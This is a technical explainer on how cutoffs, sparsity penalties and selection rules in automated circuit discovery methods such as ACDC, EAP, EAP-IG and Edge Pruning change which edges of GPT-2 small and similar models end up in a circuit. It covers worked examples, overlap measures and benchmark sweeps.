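# How pruning thresholds and sparsity settings change the circuits found in neural networks

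## What a circuit is and which choices shape it

In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and look for a small subgraph that behaves much like the whole network on some task. They first searched by hand, but now use programs for much of the search, a practice called automated circuit discovery.

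Each of these programs needs a setting that determines what stays in the subgraph: a cutoff, a penalty on size, or a rule for picking edges. On the same model and task, one setting may return thirty edges and another three thousand. It is hard to tell from the circuits alone whether the smaller one is a summary of the larger one, a fragment of it, or something else altogether, because that depends on what the program measured while finding them.

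### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP block, which processes each position separately. At the end, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

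Researchers can treat the model as a graph because its components do not overwrite each other's results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a "residual stream". Every head and MLP block reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier component. A head in the ninth layer therefore receives each earlier head's output as a separate term in its input, and an analyst can alter one term without changing the others. Each such term is an edge, a connection through which one component reads another's output.

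A circuit is a subset of the edges, or connections, between a model's parts. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components and 32,491 edges (Mahale, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*). Each head has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. The heads in layer b, counting from zero, can read from 1 + 13b earlier sources (the input embedding and 13 components per earlier layer), so each layer has 36 × (1 + 13b) edges into its heads. Its MLP block reads from the same sources and from the layer's 12 heads, and the model's output reads from all 157 sources. Across the whole model, this gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The number of possible circuits has nearly ten thousand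 digits, so nobody can try them all.

Definitions of a circuit agree that it is a subgraph of the model but differ on whether it must be the smallest one that works. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that still behaves like the whole model on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, write that they and much of the literature typically claim only to have found a sufficient set, not the smallest one. Under this looser definition, a task has many circuits, because adding edges to a sufficient set usually leaves it sufficient.

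### One ablation, step by step

In the standard test case, the model has to complete a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

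The circuit has 26 attention heads, and three groups of them perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal on and steer attention away from his name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

To find out whether an edge matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing the signal it carries. To do this, they need a second prompt that resembles the first but lacks the feature under study. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Researchers call the original sentence the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt.

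1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one edge, say from an S-inhibition head to a name mover head, give the receiver the stored output from step 1. Every other component that reads from the same S-inhibition head still gets the ordinary value.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2. If it has shrunk, the edge carried something that helped the model choose between the names.

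Testing a whole circuit takes the same operation on every edge outside it at once. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, the input to a component v becomes

Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

with one term for each edge into v. Here z is the sender's output in the current run, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside.

This version, which uses a value from another prompt, is called resample ablation. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as if it were a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar as the IOI sentences but three unrelated names. The average keeps the information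 these prompts share, which is that a name comes next, but loses which name it is.

The choice of ablation method changes what the circuit has to do. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that can be taken for granted. The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses components that only detect a political leader, since their output is the same for both prompts.

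An edge's measured effect also depends on which other parts of the model are intact. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. A component with a backup can look unimportant when a researcher ablates it alone, and a cutoff on measured effect may then exclude it from the circuit.

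### Measuring faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness is how closely the model's output survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For IOI the usual measure is the share of the logit difference recovered:

recovered = (logit difference of the circuit ÷ logit difference of the full model) × 100%

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's score. Hanna and colleagues subtract a baseline first, computing (m − b′) ÷ (b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. If b′ were 0.50, the same circuit would score 2.60 ÷ 3.06, or 85%. Either figure can exceed 100%. GPT-2 small has heads that reduce its preference for the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

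The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probabilities P with the circuit's probabilities Q over every token t in the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log[ P(t) ÷ Q(t) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the model and the circuit assign identical probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the circuit gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.02. Logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit that ranked "the" above both could still recover 100% of it, but the KL divergence would reflect the error. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe circuit metrics as "largely not standardized". Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score can change a good deal with the type of ablation.

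Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers mostly use the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Mahale's formula for chance overlap gives 0.003 for two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small. Overlap also depends on circuit size. If a looser cutoff expands a 100-edge circuit to 400 edges and keeps all of the original 100, the overlap is 0.25. A low overlap between circuits of different sizes therefore does not necessarily mean that they conflict.

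### From edge scores to a circuit

Most circuit discovery follows one pipeline, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) sets out formally. The first step is to score each edge on each prompt, either by ablating the edge or by using gradients to estimate the effect of ablating it. The scores are then averaged over the prompts, and a selection procedure uses the averages to choose a list of edges. Some methods combine these steps. For example, ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), tests edges one at a time and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold τ.

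Every step involves choices. The last column of the table marks the ones that directly determine how much of the graph is kept, and what follows is mainly about these.

| Step | Choice | Common options | Sets what stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Units of the graph | heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, learned features | |
| Score | Corrupted prompt | one name changed, all names changed, random noise added | |
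| Score | Ablation | zero, mean, resample | |
| Score | Output metric | logit difference, probability, KL divergence | |
| Score | Estimator | direct ablation, gradient approximation | |
| Average | Prompts | number, sentence templates, random seed | |
| Average | Statistic | mean, median | |
| Select | Pruning threshold | a cutoff on effect or score, such as τ | yes |
| Select | Sparsity penalty | a charge for each edge kept, with weight λ | yes |
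| Select | Selection rule | top n edges by absolute score, greedy search | yes |

Other choices matter as well, and researchers have not standardized them. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed only how they corrupted the input. They counted a head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads by swapping one name for another, and two by adding random noise.

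Selection is the step that turns an edge's continuous score into a decision to keep or remove it. With a cutoff of 0.0100, an edge that scores 0.0101 stays and one that scores 0.0099 goes. Scores are averages over prompts, so a slightly different set of prompts could reverse the two decisions. Méloux and colleagues ablated edges exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. They describe the resulting circuit as "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" rather than a product of the model alone.

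### Three questions about a change of settings

If a researcher reruns the search with a different threshold and gets a different result, three easily confused things may have changed: the list of edges, what the circuit computes, and the claim the researcher would make about the model.

Two circuits can have completely different lists of edges and still perform the same computation. Wang and colleagues give the toy case of a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If one search returned the first circuit and another returned the second, their Jaccard overlap would be zero, though both would be faithful. Circuits with nearly identical lists can also compute different things. Removing only the few edges that run from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers barely changes the IOI circuit's list, but the name movers no longer receive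 the signal that steers them away from "John". Overlap is therefore not enough to determine whether two circuits compute the same thing, which requires comparing their outputs prompt by prompt or under further ablations.

The written claim is coarser than either. Mahale uses a fixed rule to convert each circuit into a statement of its size and the band of layers (early, middle or late) where most of it lies. Fifty extra edges in the late layers might not change this statement, but if the circuit were split almost evenly between early and late layers, a handful could switch the stated band from one to the other.

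Which of these changes matters depends on how people use circuits. Researchers in the field treat published circuits as fixed references. Papers refer to "the IOI circuit", and Conmy and colleagues graded their algorithm partly by how well it recovered "canonical" circuits from earlier work. Outside the field, circuits are now being considered as audit evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and Mahale considers circuit discovery the most developed tool for supplying it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes adding mechanistic evidence to the behavioural tests that outside evaluators now run. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for "minimal circuit stories", on the grounds that they can mislead when key validity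 checks are missing. Mahale thinks that documentation based on a circuit is useful only if a second analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would file something compatible. Two analysts could meet that standard with somewhat different edge lists, but not if one attributed the behaviour to the early layers and the other to the late ones.

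## How cutoffs, penalties and selection rules work

Circuit discovery programs differ in what their main setting controls. In ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the threshold τ limits how much divergence deleting a single edge may add. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all the edges by estimated effect, and the researcher decides how many to keep. Other programs learn a mask over the edges and add a penalty, λ, for each edge kept. Depending on the algorithm, changing one of these settings may only lengthen or shorten the list of edges, or it may replace some edges with others.

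### ACDC

If G is the full model and H is what remains of it at some point in an ACDC run, the procedure that Conmy and colleagues set out is as follows:

1. Set H equal to G. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the first node and go through the edges that enter it.
3. Delete one of these edges provisionally, so that it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Call the result H_new.
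4. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. After testing every edge into the node, go on to the next node, until none are left.

Both KL divergences are averages over the prompts. The test applies to the increase that one deletion causes after the earlier deletions have been made. Later descriptions tend to be less clear about this. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes ACDC as removing any edge whose "effect on the target metric" is below the threshold, which could also mean the effect on the intact model. An appendix to the original ACDC paper prints a general version of the test with the two terms reversed, so a deletion would pass more easily the more damage it did. The algorithm listing has the terms in the order shown here.

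ACDC compares τ with the increase in divergence from each deletion, so τ does not cap the final divergence. If earlier deletions have brought the divergence to 0.300 and removing the next edge would bring it to 0.305, ACDC with τ = 0.01 removes the edge, because the increase is only 0.005. A thousand such deletions would add 5 to the divergence. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python docstrings and has 1,377 edges. With τ = 0.005, they got a circuit of 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33, which is 66 times the threshold. With τ = 0.095, they got 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2. The full model preferred the correct completion to the wrong ones by an average logit difference of 0.48. The larger circuit scored 0.58 and the smaller one −1.7, so the smaller circuit preferred a wrong completion on average.

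A value of τ is also hard to interpret without knowing the metric and ablation used. When Conmy and colleagues switched the docstring task from KL divergence to logit difference, a threshold of 0.067 gave 98 edges with activations replaced by values from corrupted prompts. Using zeros instead, with the same metric and threshold, gave 177 edges.

Deleting an edge can also raise the logit difference above the full model's value. In an early version of ACDC that maximised logit difference on the IOI task, the remaining subgraph's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Deleting a head that reduces the model's preference for the correct name improves this metric, so ACDC removes the head at any threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered such heads, but only when τ was very small.

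Working from output to input helps to keep the circuit connected. Once ACDC has deleted every edge that leaves a node, the node can no longer affect the output. Deleting its incoming edges then causes no increase in the metric, so ACDC deletes them too. The user can choose the order in which ACDC tests the edges into each node. Conmy and colleagues usually tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. For induction, the task of continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text, they got better results by testing the heads of each layer in increasing order.

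### EAP and EAP-IG

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Bhaskar and colleagues timed it on 200 IOI prompts at 18,783 seconds, or more than five hours. EAP took 21 seconds. It is faster because it estimates the effects of all the edges together, using the gradient of a loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a component's input changes. The score of the edge from u to v is

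score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. The loss L is the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that ablating the edge should hurt performance. If the sender's output were a single number that fell from 2 to 0 and the gradient were −0.5, the score would be (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1. Computing every score takes one forward pass on the corrupted prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the clean one.

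The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. If the loss is flat near the clean value and steep further on, an important edge gets a score near zero. KL divergence is the extreme case. It is zero for the unablated model and can never be negative, so the unablated model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy therefore used task metrics such as logit difference in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

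EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, reduces the problem with a technique called integrated gradients. It takes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages the results:

score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the vectors representing the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input, and m is the number of blends. With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues tried values of m up to 50 on three tasks. They used m = 5 because the circuits were about equally faithful for values above 2. At m = 2, the circuit for one task was unfaithful. Mueller and colleagues also tested a version that blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, which takes more passes.

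Averaging changes which edges rank near the top. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact ablation on six tasks. The correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one over the full list of edges, but most of those edges hardly matter to the task. Among the top 50 or so, EAP-IG agreed better with exact ablation.

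Both methods, like exact ablation of single edges, score each edge while all the others are intact, whereas ACDC tests each edge after removing some of the others. An edge with a backup can therefore score zero in a ranking but still be kept by ACDC, if ACDC has already removed the backup.

### From a ranking to a circuit

Syed and colleagues used the simplest selection rule, keeping the n edges with the largest absolute scores. A score cutoff works the same way, except that the researcher sets the minimum absolute score instead of the number of edges.

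The strongest edges may not connect to one another. A head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, so it can't pass on information about the clean prompt, and a head with no outgoing edges can't affect the result. Hanna and colleagues delete such nodes along with their edges, and repeat this until no such nodes remain. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared. Its circuit of 1,000 edges shrank to 807, and EAP-IG's shrank to 916. The circuit that a researcher tests can therefore have far fewer than the n edges they asked for.

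A greedy search avoids part of this problem by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, it considers only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and adds the one with the highest absolute score. For example, suppose a network has four routes from its inputs to its output. Two are direct edges with scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The third goes through head A, whose incoming edge scores 0.9 and outgoing edge 0.2. The fourth goes through head B, whose incoming edge scores 0.4 and outgoing edge 0.05. For n = 4, the top-n rule picks the edges with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. This leaves out both heads' outgoing edges, so the clean-up deletes their incoming edges and only the two direct edges remain. The greedy search first adds the edges with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last of these brings head A into the circuit, so the search then adds the 0.9 edge, and the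 clean-up keeps all four.

Hanna and colleagues preferred the greedy search because it gave them more faithful circuits. The search can still leave heads with no incoming edges, so they cleaned up its circuits as well. Mueller and colleagues used top-n for most methods and needed the greedy search only for information flow routes. That method scales the scores of the edges into each node to add up to 1, so a score of 0.3 at one node is not comparable with 0.3 at another.

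Researchers also have to decide how to treat negative scores. If three edges score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 and the circuit can include only two, ranking by signed score keeps 0.5 and 0.3, while ranking by absolute value keeps 0.5 and −0.4. The first circuit will probably do better on the task, but it leaves out part of what the model does. Mueller and colleagues use signed scores when they want circuits that perform well and absolute values when they want circuits that behave like the model.

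Instead of choosing n, a researcher can choose a level of performance. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches the chosen level. For a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, this takes about 15 tests, since each one halves the range of possible sizes. The search relies on performance rising steadily with size. If adding an edge with a negative effect pushes the circuit back below the target, the search may miss a smaller set that passes. Tools for graphs of learned features instead keep nodes in order of influence until together they account for a set share of the total.

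### Learned masks

Mask methods choose all the edges together by optimisation. Each edge gets a gate z between 0 and 1. At 1 the receiver gets the clean signal, at 0 it gets the corrupted one, and in between it gets a mixture. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates to minimise

KL(model‖circuit) + λ · Σ P(z_e > 0)

The sum of the gates' probabilities of being open is the expected number of open gates. Training treats the gates as random because these probabilities change smoothly, which lets gradient descent adjust them. A plain count of open gates changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. At the end of training, the program rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

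λ has the same units as τ, divergence per edge. At the best solution, every edge that stays lowers the divergence by at least λ, given the other edges in the circuit. But a particular value of λ does not carry over from one method to another. Conmy and colleagues adapted a method called Subnetwork Probing, which puts gates on whole components, and tried 32 values of λ from 0.01 to 250. Mueller and colleagues used one called uniform gradient sampling, which puts gates on edges, and chose 0.001 after searching from 0.01 down to 0.0000001.

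A fixed λ also cannot produce a circuit of every size. Suppose that the best circuits of 100, 200 and 300 edges have divergences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The program minimises divergence plus λ times size:

| Edges | Divergence | Cost at λ = 0.003 | Cost at λ = 0.004 | Cost at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

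The 200-edge circuit never minimizes the objective, because it improves on the 100-edge circuit only when λ is below 0.002 and on the 300-edge circuit only when λ is above 0.006. As λ rises past 0.004, the best solution jumps from 300 edges to 100. On a graph of divergence against size, a straight line from the 100-edge circuit to the 300-edge one passes through 0.6 at 200 edges, and the 200-edge circuit lies above it. A fixed λ can select only circuits on the convex lower boundary of such a graph, where each added edge reduces divergence by less than the one before. The boundary has gaps when edges work only in combination, because half of a mechanism then reduces divergence by much less than half as much as the whole. Gradient descent does not always find the minimum, so a real run may stop at one of the missing sizes, but changing λ is not a reliable way to reach them.

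Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, sets a target for the size instead. If s is the share of edges that the mask currently removes and t is the target share, the loss is

KL(model‖circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

During training, the program adjusts both λs to increase the penalty for as long as s differs from t. The squared term makes the missing sizes reachable. If the target in the example is 200 edges, this term penalizes the circuits of 100 and 300 edges, and once λ₂ is large enough, the 200-edge circuit has the lowest total loss.

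Runs tended to settle slightly below the target t, the fraction of edges to remove. In the experiments on GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues raised t from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, to final values as high as 1.1. A target above 1 is impossible to reach, but it pushed the runs to very small circuits. Runs with edge gates alone had trouble getting small enough, so the researchers also added a gate for each component that can cut all of the component's outgoing edges at once.

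Even Edge Pruning ends with a cutoff. Some gates finish training at intermediate values, so the program takes the average gate value as the share of edges to keep and searches for the rounding threshold that keeps that share. This threshold was usually between 0.2 and 0.8. A user can pick a different threshold to get a circuit of an exact size. The result also depends somewhat on the random seed, which sets the gates' starting values.

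### What moving a cutoff does to overlap

If a researcher cuts two circuits from the same ranking, the smaller one is always contained in the larger one. With k edges in the smaller and k′ in the larger, they share k edges and have k′ between them, so their Jaccard overlap is

J = k ÷ k′

Doubling the circuit's size therefore gives an overlap of 0.5, and growing it from 200 edges to 1,000 gives 0.2, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

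The greedy search also produces nested circuits, since a run to 300 edges begins with the same 200 steps as a run to 200. The circuits are still nested after the clean-up, because each edge that stays in the smaller circuit lies on an unbroken path from input to output, and the larger circuit contains the same path. The formula then applies to the sizes after the clean-up. It no longer applies if the researcher changes the prompts, the metric or the ablation, because these change the scores and so may change the ranking.

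The circuits ACDC finds at different thresholds need not be nested, because each deletion changes the conditions for later tests. For example, suppose a model has two edges, a and b, that both carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated, and its output is the larger of a and 0.85b. For simplicity, the test here measures the fall in output instead of the increase in divergence. If ACDC tests a first, deleting it lowers the output by 0.15, from 1 to 0.85.

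- With τ = 0.1, this is too much, so a stays. Deleting b then changes nothing, so b goes. The circuit is {a}.
- With τ = 0.2, the loss of 0.15 is acceptable, so a goes. Deleting b would now lower the output by 0.85, so b stays. The circuit is {b}.

A small change in τ has replaced the whole circuit with one of the same size, and the overlap is zero.

Learned masks can produce nested or non-nested circuits, depending on what the researcher changes. Changing λ or the target requires training a new mask, which need not contain the old one. But if the researcher trains one mask and changes only the rounding threshold, the circuits are nested. Mueller and colleagues do something similar with uniform gradient sampling. They score each edge by its learned probability of belonging to the circuit, then use a single ranking to select circuits of every size.

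When two circuits differ in size, it helps to report what share of the smaller circuit's edges also appear in the larger one. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges for two ways of prompting CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with about 3.9 million edges. The circuits shared 653 edges, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.35. The maximum possible overlap for circuits of these sizes is 0.71. The larger circuit contained 63% of the smaller one's edges.

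The other reference point is the overlap that two unrelated circuits would have by chance. If each is a random set of k edges from a graph of |E| edges, a given edge of the first has a probability of k ÷ |E| of being in the second. They share k² ÷ |E| edges on average, and together they contain 2k minus that number. Dividing one by the other gives approximately

J_random = k ÷ (2|E| − k)

For 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this gives the chance overlap of 0.003 mentioned earlier. Chance overlap rises with circuit size, to 0.016 for 1,000 edges and 0.33 for half of the edges.

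Even a small overlap can beat this baseline. Two random circuits of 200 edges share 1.2 edges on average. Hanna and colleagues test overlaps for significance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of sharing a given number of edges by chance. The probability that two such random circuits share ten or more edges is below one in a million, yet ten shared edges are an overlap of only 0.026. Comparing circuits for different tasks gives a stricter baseline. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between such circuits. Two circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.1 would therefore be far above chance but no more alike than circuits for different tasks often are.

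### Redundant edges and the order of deletion

A small example shows how the methods differ when a model has two ways to do the same thing. Let a model have four edges, a, b, c and d, and let its output be

output = max(a, b) + 0.3c + 0.1d

Each edge carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated. The full output is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. Edges a and b are backups for each other, so either alone can supply the first term.

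Ablating one edge at a time gives scores of 0 for a, 0 for b, 0.3 for c and 0.1 for d. A score cutoff of 0.2 keeps only c, and the circuit recovers 0.3 ÷ 1.4, or 21%, of the output. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 adds d and raises this to 29%. No cutoff above zero recovers more, because a and b carry most of the output but score 0.

Sequential deletion, as in ACDC, avoids this failure. Suppose that it tests a first, again using the fall in output. Deleting a costs nothing, so a goes. Deleting b would now cost 1, so b stays. If it tests b first, b goes and a stays. The tests on c and d come out the same in either order:

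| τ | Circuit if a comes first | Circuit if b comes first | Output recovered by either | Overlap of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {b, c, d} | {a, c, d} | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | {b, c} | {a, c} | 93% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | {b} | {a} | 71% | 0 |

In every row, the order of testing changes one edge but does not affect the output. The overlap falls as τ rises only because the shared edges drop out. Sparser circuits can therefore look less stable than larger ones even when redundancy is the same. Within each column the circuits are nested, so raising τ from 0.05 to 0.2 with the order fixed gives an overlap of 2 ÷ 3. Reversing the order at τ = 0.2 changes the edge list more than this fourfold change in threshold does.

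A learned mask gives the same result. If its loss is the shortfall from 1.4 plus λ for each edge kept, then at λ = 0.2 the circuits {a, c} and {b, c} both have a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and every other circuit has a higher loss. The starting values of the gates determine which of the two the program returns.

Averaging gradients can keep backup edges that a single gradient scores at zero. Conmy and colleagues write this kind of redundancy as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals max(a, b). Its gradient is zero when both inputs are 1, so EAP scores both edges at zero. EAP-IG with five blends takes the gradient with all the inputs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient for each of a and b is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each edge scores an average of 0.4. A cutoff of 0.2 now keeps a, b and c, including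 both backups, and recovers 93%.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a one-layer transformer they had built with two heads in this arrangement. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the second, because the output then depended on it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the arrangement an OR gate and reach the same conclusions for the wider families of methods, finding that sequential search and learned masks keep some of an OR gate's inputs, while plain gradient estimates such as EAP's miss them all.

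They address this by testing in both directions, ablating edges in a clean run and restoring edges in a corrupted one. In the example, restoring either a or b alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so both score highly. The method still needs ablation because when an output requires two edges at once (an AND gate, in their terms), restoring only one of them has no effect.

Chen and colleagues used this to estimate how much redundancy adds to the differences between runs on GPT-2 small. They generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, testing in both directions reduced this count by an average of 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. Each swapped edge adds two to the count, so the ACDC reduction corresponds to about 11 swaps in a circuit of 1,000 edges. The redundancy this test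 can detect therefore accounts for a small part of an ACDC circuit of that size and a somewhat larger part of Edge Pruning's learned mask.

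## Threshold sweeps and selection rules on benchmark tasks

Researchers can score a threshold or selection rule by comparing the edges it keeps with a previously identified circuit, or by plotting how faithful its circuits are at each size. Early tests mainly used the first method, and the current benchmark mainly uses the second.

### ACDC against hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. They took circuits from earlier work, labelled the edges in them as positives and all the model's other edges as negatives, and ran ACDC at many values of τ. For each run they computed two rates:

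true-positive rate = reference edges kept ÷ all reference edges

false-positive rate = other edges kept ÷ all other edges

Raising the threshold τ shrinks the circuit and moves both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate from near 1 to near 0. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates the edges that belong in the circuit from those that don't, and about 0.5 if the method does no better than chance.

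Three of the five reference circuits came from language models. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, the Greater-Than circuit has 262, and the docstring circuit has 37. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The other two circuits came from tiny transformers that the Tracr compiler built from written programs, so the researchers knew the algorithms in advance. One transformer reverses a list, and the other tracks the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

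The table gives ACDC's AUC for each combination of metric and ablation. The task metric is, for example, logit difference for IOI and squared error for the Tracr models. The Tracr models have no KL divergence because their outputs are not probabilities.

| Task | KL, corrupted prompts | Task metric, corrupted prompts | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
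| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Tracr, reversal | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC had a higher AUC on all three language tasks than both Subnetwork Probing (the mask method described earlier) and HISP, which ranks components by a gradient score. On IOI with logit difference instead, ACDC's AUC fell to 0.59 and HISP had the highest, at 0.84. On the Tracr models, ACDC recovered the whole circuit at any positive threshold when it ablated with zeros, but no threshold separated the edges well when it used corrupted prompts.

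Individual runs from the sweeps show the effect of τ. On IOI, ACDC returned nine heads with τ = 0.0575 and a coarser graph that did not split each head's inputs. All nine were in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. With τ = 0.00398 and the finer graph, ACDC returned 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the heads that lower the model's preference for the correct name, but also many heads that were not in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

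A sweep with a poor AUC can still include a good threshold. On Greater-Than, using the task metric and τ = 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The AUC for that metric was only 0.46, partly because Conmy and colleagues joined the points of each curve pessimistically, giving a method no credit for true positives between two tested thresholds. A circuit with 68 of the 262 reference edges and no wrong ones starts the curve at a true positive rate of 0.26, and the curve stays there until another threshold recovers more of the reference edges.

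### What the reference circuits leave open

The AUC gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive scale, but researchers would use only a small part of it. On IOI, a false-positive rate of 10% means more than 3,000 wrong edges, three times as many edges as the reference circuit contains. Conmy and colleagues note that most of the points on their curves came from runs that kept over 10% of the edges, although they did not expect such runs to matter much for circuit discovery. The docstring model has the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if ACDC's 258-edge circuit at τ = 0.005 included all 37 reference edges, the other 221 edges, or 86% of the circuit, would be wrong, yet the false-positive rate would be only 16%.

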